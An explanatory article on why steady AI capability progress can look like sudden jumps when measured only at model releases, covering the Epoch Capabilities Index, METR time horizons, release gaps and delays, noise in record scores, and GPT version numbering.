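# Apparent jumps in AI capability: how a steady trend looks when it is seen only at releases

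## Capability trends, releases and what counts as a jump

AI companies improve their models all year, but outsiders can usually test a model only after its release. The public therefore sees AI progress as a series of dated points, one per release. When a new model scores far above the last one, commentators tend to call it a jump. Sometimes they are right, and the technology has begun to advance faster. In other cases, most of the gain is ordinary progress that built up over a long wait between releases. The difference matters because forecasters extrapolate from these points, and at least one company, Anthropic, has written a safety rule that applies once progress speeds up enough.

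If a line on a chart rises by one unit every month, someone who reads it only at the end of January, March, October and December sees 1, 3, 10 and 12. The rises between readings are 2, 7 and 2. The middle one looks like a leap, but it is larger only because seven months passed instead of two. If the observer also assumes that the line stays flat between readings, it will look like a staircase with one step much taller than the others.

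A *step* here is the difference between two successive points on the public record, whatever its cause. The tall stair is a *sampling artifact*, a feature of the plotted data caused by the timing of the measurements. But trends do sometimes change. After a *level shift*, progress continues at its old rate from a higher starting point. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate itself, and an *outlier* is one release off the trend line, with later releases back on it. Four observations can miss these as easily as they can falsely suggest them. If the line had stayed flat from March to September and then risen sharply in October, the observer would have recorded the same four numbers.

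### Three curves

People who argue about the pace of AI often have different curves in mind. The *capability trend* is the path over time of the best AI ability that exists, including in models that no outsider has tried. The *public frontier* is the best ability among released models, and it can rise only on release days. It trails the capability trend by the *release delay*, the time between a company having a capability and the public getting it. A third curve is what observers believe, which depends on the results they have read.

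People's beliefs about AI capability can lag well behind even the best publicly released models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model. It may skip some releases entirely, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results. In early September 2026, the page still listed GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, among the models without a figure.

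In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast how long a software task, measured in human working time, the best model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time of 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best model. By early March, with ten months of the year left, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

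In November 2026 all three curves diverged in a single case. Anthropic had given METR's investigators deep access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had not seen the unredacted version. She concluded from the public part that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and she called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. The progress had built up over twelve months, but her estimate changed within days of the report's publication.

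### Two measures of ability

A single benchmark makes a poor vertical axis for any of these curves. Every model scores close to 0% on a test that is too hard and close to 100% on one that is too easy, so each benchmark is informative only for the few years, or months, when scores fall in between.

The research group Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which places many benchmarks on one scale. The idea resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing. Two pupils who sat different exams are still comparable if enough other pupils sat both, because a statistician can estimate the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks, rather than single questions, as the exam items. Their equation is

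score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model three units above scores 95%. The computer adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. In the original paper there were 1,324 of these, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

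The best models' estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time. This is modest evidence for a steady trend, because the equation does not include dates and so the method did not assume one.

Epoch AI rescales the raw scores for publication so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Small differences mean little. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7, but the 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. The doubling that Cotra described is on the AECI scale.

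METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It then has the AI agent attempt each task six times, fits a logistic curve of the agent's success against the human time, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually works much faster than a human would, and its chance of success varies between two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR found that, among tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and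 was inconsistent on the rest.

In the 2025 paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has since picked up. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to press coverage of the update, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

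Estimates of individual horizons are rough. METR (2026) put the historical error at a factor of about two in each direction, and noted that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The doubling time is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift single horizons by a factor of 2.3. This makes jumps hard to establish, because a claim of a jump rests on one or two individual horizons, which are the least certain part of the data.

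### Smooth on which scale?

Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After one year it is 8 hours, after two years 64, and after three years 512. On an ordinary chart, the curve steepens sharply because the first year adds 7 hours and the third adds 448. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the same numbers form a straight line.

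Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style capability tracks the *logarithm* of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), and when Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling. A straight line on the ECI is therefore an exponential in hours. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.5 at 150.0 and Opus 4.6 at 155.0, a respectable but ordinary difference. In hours, the time horizon rose from about five to about twelve, an increase larger than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon. On these numbers, whether Opus 4.6 looks like a jump depends almost entirely on which measure is used.

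There may be no correct axis for measuring capability. The ECI's spacing comes from the logistic curve, which its makers chose for simplicity, and a different S-shaped curve would change it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's time-horizon data on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, and a model crossing the easier range would seem to leap without having improved much. A post called *How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic assumption makes a straight line on the log scale almost inevitable once each new model solves an additional task or so. That seems too strong as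 a general claim, since the doubling time has changed, but it is a fair warning against treating the line's straightness as a law of nature.

Changing the scale on which ability is measured preserves the order of the models and would preserve a true break, in which ability rose by a finite amount instantly. It does not preserve slopes, so "progress has sped up" is always a claim about a particular scale. Below, a jump means a rise larger than the earlier rate predicts, on a named scale.

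### The argument that jumps are apparent

The case for treating many jumps as artifacts has four parts:

1. The underlying capability trend is smooth.
2. Observers see it only at releases.
3. Between releases, they carry the last value forward.
4. So they see jumps that the trend does not contain.

The second premise is nearly true. METR sometimes tests models before release, but its policy is to publish a model's time horizon only once the model is public. Its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic was an exception.

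The third describes a habit more than a necessity. Leaderboards and news reports treat the newest record as the state of the art until something beats it, and the usual *best-so-far line* on a chart does the same. An analyst can instead draw a sloping line from each record to the next. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data both ways, along with two variants that used only the release points, and its main conclusions held in all four. But if ability really did leap between two records, the sloping line hides the leap by spreading it evenly over the months between them.

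The conclusion follows from the three premises, but a staircase in the data does not show that the underlying trend is smooth. A trend with real jumps would also produce a staircase, and the release record alone may not distinguish the two. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise.

### Is the underlying trend smooth?

One reason to expect smooth progress is that it may come from many small, mostly independent improvements (better data, faster chips, tidier code, new training tricks), so that good and bad luck average out. Suppose discoveries arrive at random and each adds the same amount. With an average of *n* discoveries a year, the yearly total typically varies by about 1/√*n* of its mean. That is 10% with 100 discoveries a year, which would be hard to notice, and 50% with four, which would make some years look like breakthroughs and others like stagnation.

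Growth in computing power also steadies the trend. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. On a log scale this product becomes a sum, so compute that grows at a steady rate contributes a straight line, and any uneven gains in algorithmic efficiency are added to it.

A third reason concerns what researchers choose to publish. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, looks at records on ImageNet, a long-running image-recognition benchmark. Batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network in a stable range during training, was a large advance, and current models would do much worse without it. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt's explanation is that the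 researchers had little reason to keep improving the result once they held the record. This supports the first premise in an odd way, because it explains why *published* records improve smoothly even though the underlying advances may be abrupt. Greenblatt concluded that smooth progress on benchmarks is weak evidence that progress will be smooth when the incentives change.

Recent progress looks smooth. Epoch AI fits a straight line, rising 14 points a year, through the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) None of the 13 is more than about 2.2 points from the line, which is less than two months of progress. The fit is close partly because the line was fitted to these same models, and models that set no record were left out. It is still a tight fit for a period with so many new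 training methods and several competing companies.

A sudden increase in effort did not obviously produce a sudden result either. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, might push the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Progress was faster that year, but there were no very large jumps. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the time horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

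The arrival of reasoning models is the best evidence for lumps in the trend. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. Progress sped up on three of the measures, and the best fit for those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. On this evidence, the trend since 2023 has at least one real break. The fourth measure, based on a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no sign of a break.

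It is harder to say which insight caused the faster trend. A contributor to the discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* checked two candidates against the time-horizon data. Training on human feedback came too early, with InstructGPT in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning came too late. The faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. With so few data points, the start date could easily be off by some months, so the timing does not rule out reasoning models. It does suggest that several changes overlapped. Epoch AI likewise lists more computing power used when answering, heavier reinforcement learning and the reasoning text itself as arriving within the same few months.

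Commenters on Greenblatt's ImageNet post also raised a general argument for expecting jumps, which is that young technologies advance in bigger steps than mature ones. The first aeroplanes improved abruptly, while today's airliners get slightly better each year. If the most powerful AI needs a few ideas that nobody has had yet, it will be a young technology when it arrives, even if present AI is mature. One reply was that AI already looks mature, with a great many people working hard for small gains. Another commenter pointed out that even a crowded field can overlook a simple and important idea for a long time.

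### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have a well-known older version of this disagreement. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an extraordinarily capable AI, someone will have built one that is slightly worse. He thinks that once a problem attracts enough money and people, researchers make the available improvements in order, so progress is steady. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that large insights will change what AI systems can do, and that such insights are hard to foresee even if they seem to fit a trend afterwards.

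The usual labels for the two views, "continuous" and "discontinuous", are misleading. Both views can be drawn as staircases. In terms of the random discoveries above, Christiano's view has a large *n* and low steps, while Yudkowsky's has a small *n* and high ones. From a distance, the low steps look like a ramp. Continuity also doesn't make a curve predictable. An S-curve is continuous, but someone who has seen only its lower half cannot tell where it will level off, whereas a staircase with even steps is discontinuous and easy to extend. The two camps mostly disagree about whether future progress will resemble past progress.

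A smooth trend is not necessarily slow or safe. Cotra's extrapolation from the Anthropic report is a smooth curve in which AI speeds up AI research, which then produces better AI. She writes that the curve, taken naively, reaches superintelligence within a year.

For the first premise, then, "smooth" can only mean that sudden rises in the underlying capability trend are small compared with the differences between successive releases. This is easier to check when releases are frequent. Between February and June 2026, the ECI record was broken every four to seven weeks, so a sudden rise worth six months of progress would have stood out from the points on either side. In a gap of a year or more, the same rise would be hard to distinguish from a year of somewhat faster progress.

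## How a straight line becomes a staircase

Suppose the capability trend really is a straight line, so that the best model in existence at time *t* has ability

C(t) = a + b × t

where *a* is the starting level and *b* is the rate of progress. A company releases its best model, waits for a release gap of length *g*, and then releases its best model again. The public record rises by

step = b × g

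The size of the step does not depend on the starting level. Someone who sees only the step cannot tell whether it is large because capability rose quickly or because the wait between releases was long.

On the ECI, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year. At that steady rate, a gap of one month between releases would produce a step of 1.2 points, three months 3.5 points, and a year 14 points. A gap of 29 months, about the wait between GPT-4 and GPT-5, would produce a step of 34 points.

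The differences look larger on a scale of hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.2 in one month, 1.8 in three months, 10 in a year and roughly 270 in 29 months. A headline about a tenfold improvement over a year is therefore consistent with a steady trend.

Dividing the size of a step by the time since the previous release gives the rate of progress. A 10-point step after a year looks bigger than a 5-point step after two months, but the first is a rate of 10 points a year and the second is 30. For the time horizon, the rate is the number of doublings divided by the time between releases.

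Dividing the step between two models by the time between their releases gives an unreliable rate when that time is short, because a release can have more than one valid date. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, to 5 February 2026 and the next record holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, to 5 March, 28 days later. But according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists what the company offers to outside developers, GPT-5.3 Codex reached them only on 24 February, nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro. The step between the two models is 2.3 ECI points, which is a rate of 30 points a year over 28 days or 94 over nine days. If the gap had been a year, the same 19-day disagreement would have changed the rate by only about 5%.

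### How long the gaps are in 2026

The time between releases depends heavily on which models are counted. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven companies released between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. The average time between launches was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. If the frontier had risen by a steady 14 points a year, the average gap would have contained 1.5 points of progress in 2023 and 0.3 in 2026.

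Much of this compression comes from counting different companies' launches together, as Segreto points out. If seven companies each launch a model every 56 days, there is a launch every 8 days on average. If an eighth company joins at the same pace, the average gap falls to 7 days, although no company has sped up.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list six launch dates for new Claude models in 2025, on average 55 days apart, and 13 in 2026 up to 9 November, on average 23 days apart. Segreto's figure for Anthropic in 2026, up to July, is 29 days. The release notes give the same figure without Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered by invitation only, and 24 days with it. Segreto's count for Meta is less accurate. It includes no frontier language model after April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026.

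Most launches are of smaller or cheaper models that were never likely to surpass the best existing models. The table separates them from launches at the top of each company's range. Anthropic's top models are the Opus models until June and the Fable models afterwards. OpenAI's are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google's are Gemini 3.1 Pro, launched in February, and Gemini 4 Argon, launched in October, with only lighter models such as Flash and Flash-Lite in between. The first column leaves out voice, image and robotics models, routine updates to chat models, and Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download.

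| Company | Average days between launches of any new language model, 2026 | Average days between launches at the top of the range, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (to 9 November) | 23 | 55 |
| OpenAI (to 9 July; top of the range to 3 September) | 35 | 61 |
| Google (to 13 October) | 39 | 236 |

By the same count, the three companies together launched language models on 17 different dates between 5 February and 24 July, or about every 11 days. The pace has not obviously dropped since. OpenAI's list of announcements includes GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol after GPT-6 Astra, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that another large Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, was in use by 23 November.

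The gap between records is the relevant one for judging a step on the public frontier. It averaged 41 days in the first half of 2026, about five times the gap between launches, and then grew. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June, and none of the 20 later models that Epoch AI had scored by 1 September had beaten it. Someone watching the launches that summer would have thought AI was moving very quickly, but the best-so-far line was flat.

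### Delays before release

So far, every newly released model has been the best one in existence. If there is a release delay, and at time *t* it is L(t), the public has the ability that existed at time t − L(t):

P(t) = a + b × (t − L(t))

The slope of this curve is

observed slope = b × (1 − dL/dt)

where dL/dt is the rate at which the delay itself changes, for example in months of delay per month. A constant delay has no effect on the slope. It only lowers the public curve, by 7 points if the delay is six months and progress runs at 14 points a year.

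If the delay shrinks from eight months to two over the course of a year, dL/dt is −6/12, or −0.5, and the public sees progress at 1.5 times the true rate, or 21 points that year instead of 14. If the delay then stays at two months, the observed rate drops back to 14 points the next year. The extra 7 points are six months of progress that the company had already made but not yet released. A chart of released models would show a fast year followed by a return to the normal rate from a higher level, even though capability grew at a constant rate throughout.

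Shortening the delay can add only so much to observed progress, because a delay cannot fall below zero. A company that starts eight months ahead of its customers can add at most eight months of progress, worth 9.3 points. But a delay can grow without limit. If it grows from two months to eight over a year, observed progress falls to 7 points, half the true rate. If it grows by one month every month, the public frontier stops advancing while the capability trend keeps rising.

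The same thing happens on a small scale between any two releases. L, the age of the public's best model, grows by one day each day until the next launch, so the slope of the public frontier is b × (1 − 1), or zero. These periods are the flat parts of the staircase. At the launch, L drops all at once and the public frontier jumps.

For two separate releases, the step formula becomes

step = b × (g − ΔL)

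where ΔL is the change in delay from the first model to the second. Suppose a company releases two models three months apart, the first after a six-month delay and the second after one month. Eight months of development lie between them, so the step is 9.3 points. An observer who carefully divides by the three-month gap gets 37 points a year, more than two and a half times the true rate. Dividing by the gap corrects for uneven releases only if the delay is stable, and outsiders usually don't know the delay.

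Safety testing gives companies a reason to change their release schedules. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add tests after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the highest risk level in its safety policy, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model came out on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers got it some days later.

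One late release can distort the record twice. For example, three models might be due at months 0, 3 and 6, each 3.5 points better than the last. The second is finished on time, but extra testing delays its release to month 4. The third arrives on schedule. Both steps are still 3.5 points, but the first now takes four months and the second takes two, which gives rates of 10.5 and then 21 points a year. The extra month of testing makes steady progress look as if it slowed down and then doubled in speed.

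A model can also have different delays for different subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For those requests, the public frontier on 9 June stayed where it had been since May, even though the ECI record rose. If Anthropic later relaxes this filter, the public frontier in those subjects will rise without a new model.

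### Noise and records

If a steady rate and the gaps between releases fully explained the size of the steps, the tallest steps would follow the longest gaps. The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's dates and scores, shows the 12 steps between the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record.

| New record holder | Days since last record | Step in ECI points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 23 |
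| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 2.0 | 7 |
| o3 | 16 | 2.4 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 55 | 0.5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.5 | 16 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.8 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | 6 |

The steps after the two longest gaps were 6.0 and 2.0 points, and the step after the shortest was 2.4. If we exclude the first row, longer gaps go with slightly smaller steps, so differences in the time between releases don't seem to explain every step.

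The reason is that each score is the trend plus some noise. Part of the noise is measurement error, and part is real variation, since some models turn out better than others made at the same time. The 13 models scatter around their fitted line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. A step is the difference between two scores, so it contains the noise of both, about 1.6 points if the two are independent. The average gap in the table is 53 days, and the trend rises by 2.0 points in that time. At gaps this short, noise affects the size of a step almost as much as the trend does. Over a year-long gap, the trend would contribute 14 points and the noise still only 1.6, so the gap would account for nearly all of the step. The argument from release gaps is therefore strong for the long waits of earlier years but rather weak for two records a few weeks apart.

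Noise in one model's score also affects two steps. If noise pushes the score too high, the step up to it is larger and the next one is smaller. That may be why o3's fast rise came just before a long wait for a half-point gain, and why GPT-5.5 Pro's large step came just before Fable 5's small one.

Plotting only the record scores distorts the trend further. A hypothetical company releases a model every month, on a trend that starts at 100 and rises by 14 points a year. Chance shifts the first seven scores by 0, +3, −1, −0.5, +0.5, −2 and +1 points, giving 100.0, 104.2, 101.3, 103.0, 105.2, 103.8 and 108.0. Only the first, second, fifth and seventh models set records and appear on the chart. It shows a gain of 4.2 points in one month, 1.0 in the next three months and 2.8 in the last two, which are yearly rates of 50, 4 and 17 points. The apparent breakthrough and the stagnation after it both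 come from the 3 points that chance added to the second model's score.

More releases mean more chances to be lucky. Suppose that several equally good models come out in the same quarter, and that their scores vary around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score exceeds the true value by the following amounts:

| Number of equal models | Expected excess of the best score |
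|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

The best of ten models beats the best of three by about 1.4 points, even though the models themselves are no better. If the industry moved from three such models a quarter to ten over the course of a year, the best-so-far line would rise by about 15.4 points that year instead of 14. As with a shrinking delay, the effect ends when the change ends. If the industry then kept releasing ten models a quarter, the line would stay about 3 points too high but would be no steeper. Epoch AI notes that a higher cadence of releases "mechanically looks like faster progress", and it draws sloping lines between records to avoid this.

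How much this matters depends on the kind of noise. If it is measurement error, the record holder's score is probably too high and would fall on a fresh test. If it is real variation between models, the best of ten is better than the best of three, and its users benefit. The public frontier has then risen, even though the typical new model has not improved.

The effect is also smaller than a simple count of launches suggests. Ten models count as ten draws only if all of them are near the frontier and their errors are independent. Of the 20 models that Epoch AI scored after Fable 5, only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within two points of its score. A light model that starts ten points below the record will not break it by luck. Models from the same company often share data and methods, so their errors are likely to go in the same direction.

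A best-so-far line also can never fall. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and wrote in its entry for 1 July that it had "restored access" to the model. So the public could not use the record holder for part of June, though the chart shows no break in the record.

### When the lead changes hands

The public frontier is usually a mixture of several companies' models, and a mixture can bend even when none of its parts do.

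Suppose two companies each improve at a constant rate. Company A starts at 100 points and gains 6 a year, while company B starts at 92 and gains 14. Both are at 106 after one year, and after two years A is at 112 and B at 120. The frontier, which is the higher of the two scores, rises by 6 points in the first year and 14 in the second. Progress appears to more than double in speed after the first year because B, which was already gaining 14 points a year while it was behind, takes the lead.

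With straight lines, this kind of bend can only go upwards. A company that overtakes the leader must be on a steeper line, and only a company on a still steeper line can overtake it. If each company progresses at a constant rate, the group as a whole will therefore appear to progress steadily or accelerate.

Release dates can exaggerate the bend. Suppose company A releases a model every six months, with scores of 100, 103, 106 and 109 at months 0, 6, 12 and 18. Company B releases models only at months 9 and 21, with scores of 102.5 and 116.5. B's first model falls just short of A's 103, so it never appears on the frontier. Its second beats A's latest by 7.5 points after a gap of three months, which is a rate of 30 points a year. Neither company has progressed at half that rate, which is inflated because it measures B's progress from A's last release. B gained 14 points in the twelve months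 after its own previous model.

In this example, anyone who uses the best available model does get faster improvement from the second year on, so the bend is not exactly an illusion. A forecaster should expect the faster improvement to continue for as long as B keeps its pace. The only mistake would be to look for an event at the end of the first year, such as a discovery, that made progress faster. A forecaster who had followed B from the start would have expected the bend.

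In the actual ECI record, the effect seems to be small. The lead passed from one company to another in five of the 12 steps. Across those five, the top score rose at 15.6 points a year, compared with 14.4 across the other seven. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-holding models, so for most of the period the frontier consisted nearly entirely of one company's models.

### What sparse points cannot show

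None of these effects establishes that the trend was steady. Suppose that one model scores 140 and the next, a year later, scores 154. Here are some of the paths that fit:

- The trend rose by 14 points a year throughout.
- It rose by 7 points a year, and a discovery in the fifth month added another 7 points overnight.
- It rose by 7 points a year except for three months in which it rose at a rate of 35.
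- It rose at 7 points a year for the first six months and at 21 for the last six.

A straight line between the two points is the simplest of these paths, and perhaps a sensible default, but the two scores fit the others equally well. The last path is the most worrying for a forecaster, because the rate of progress tripled in the middle of the year and has stayed at the new level, yet the published scores match the old trend exactly. If the next release comes after another year, it will show a step of 21 points. Observers will then notice the change eighteen months late, and may well credit it to the newest model.

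More frequent releases narrow the possibilities, but noise limits how far. With 1.6 points of noise in each step, a single step has to exceed the expected gain by about 3 points, or nearly three months of progress, before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Even in early 2026, when releases were frequent, a sudden rise worth six or eight weeks of progress could have gone unnoticed, or noise of the same size could have been mistaken for a real rise.

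The arrival of reasoning models is ambiguous in the same way. When OpenAI released the first of them on 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's fitted line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models. The released models are consistent with either a jump of that size in the underlying trend or faster progress that began earlier, in models that nobody outside the company could test. The line for reasoning models is steeper, and if extended backwards it meets the other line in early February 2024, seven months before the release.

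The choice of releases to compare can also decide whether progress appears to be speeding up. Segreto suggests watching whether the gap between releases shrinks while the improvement per release holds steady, which would mean that progress is accelerating. This is the right test under the step formula. It shows no acceleration when the ECI records are split at GPT-5, released in August 2025. The average gap fell from 66 days to 44, and the average step fell in the same proportion, from 2.7 points to 1.8, so the rate was just under 15 points a year both before and after the split. If the records are split at GPT-5 Pro, the next record holder, the rate rises from 13 points a year to 18, an increase of more than 40%. GPT-5 Pro lies further below the trend line than any other record holder, so splitting there makes the first period look slow and the second look fast.

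Fitting curves to all the points at once is better than comparing two periods, but it has the same weakness. On each of the three measures that showed acceleration, Epoch AI found that several different accelerating curves fitted well, including one that rises to infinity at a finite date, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no break, but its data covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI notes that so short a record gives limited power to detect a break, so the analysis could have missed a real one.

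A period without a new record is just as hard to interpret. By 3 September 2026, twelve weeks after Fable 5, Epoch AI's trend line had risen to 165.3, almost three points above Fable 5's score. The 90% prediction interval for a new record on that date ran from 162.0 to 170.8. A model that barely beat Fable 5 would have looked like stagnation, and one that beat it by eight points would have looked like a breakthrough, but both would have been within the interval and compatible with the old trend.

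## Version numbers as a measure of progress: GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

The size of a step depends on which two releases people compare, and many compare one whole version number with the next. OpenAI's GPT series is easy to compare this way because GPT-3 (May 2020), GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) look like successive generations. But OpenAI chooses the version numbers, and no rule fixes how much better a model has to be to get the next one.

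GPT version numbers once roughly tracked the computing power used in training. OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT with around 100 times as much as the previous one, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Wildeford's newsletter post about the release, *GPT-5*, describes the half-numbers as tenfold steps, so a reader who knew the pattern would have expected GPT-5 to use ten times the computing power of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

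OpenAI could easily have given the name GPT-5 to another model. The newsletter Understanding AI described GPT-4.5 as the model everyone had expected to be GPT-5. It was much larger than GPT-4, but its performance was so disappointing that OpenAI gave it a lesser number. Wildeford reports a rumour that OpenAI also considered the name for o1 and o3, its first two generations of reasoning models. Both writers think o1 most deserved the name. OpenAI eventually used it for a reorganisation of its chatbot, ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "a system that integrates a lot of our technology", so that users would no longer have to pick from a long list of models.

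### Two steps at nearly the same rate

METR's time horizon is one of the few measures that cover all three models. In METR's original estimates, GPT-3 had a horizon of 9 seconds, GPT-4 about 5 minutes, and GPT-5 2 hours and 17 minutes. Epoch AI calculated the two rises as 36-fold and 25-fold, so the second was smaller.

It also took less time. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. In doublings, the two rates are nearly the same:

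- GPT-3 to GPT-4: log₂ 36 = 5.17 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.6 months.
- GPT-4 to GPT-5: log₂ 25 = 4.64 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months.

If the horizon had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have risen 21-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It rose 25-fold. The difference is far too small to count as an acceleration, because each horizon could be wrong by a factor of two. If the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were off by one doubling in either direction, the horizon could have doubled as quickly as every 5 months or as slowly as every 8.

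METR's revised estimates of January 2026 changed which of the two leaps was larger. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to different software. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Retesting GPT-3 would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and METR did not do it, so the revised figure for the first step below combines an old estimate with a new one.

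| Step | Months | Rise, original estimates | Months per doubling | Rise, revised estimates | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 36-fold | 6.6 | 23-fold | 7.5 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 6.2 | 61-fold | 4.9 |

Both rounds of testing used the same models. The smaller leap became the larger one, which METR thinks is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Any argument based on the relative size of these two leaps therefore depends on which version of the test is used.

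### How people received GPT-5

Much of the press treated GPT-5 as a sign that AI was stalling. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", and the *Financial Times* asked, "Is AI hitting a wall?" Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects these headlines and argues against them. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

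Some of the disappointment had little to do with GPT-5's ability. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes a messy launch, with mislabelled charts and faulty live demonstrations. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning, and within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o.

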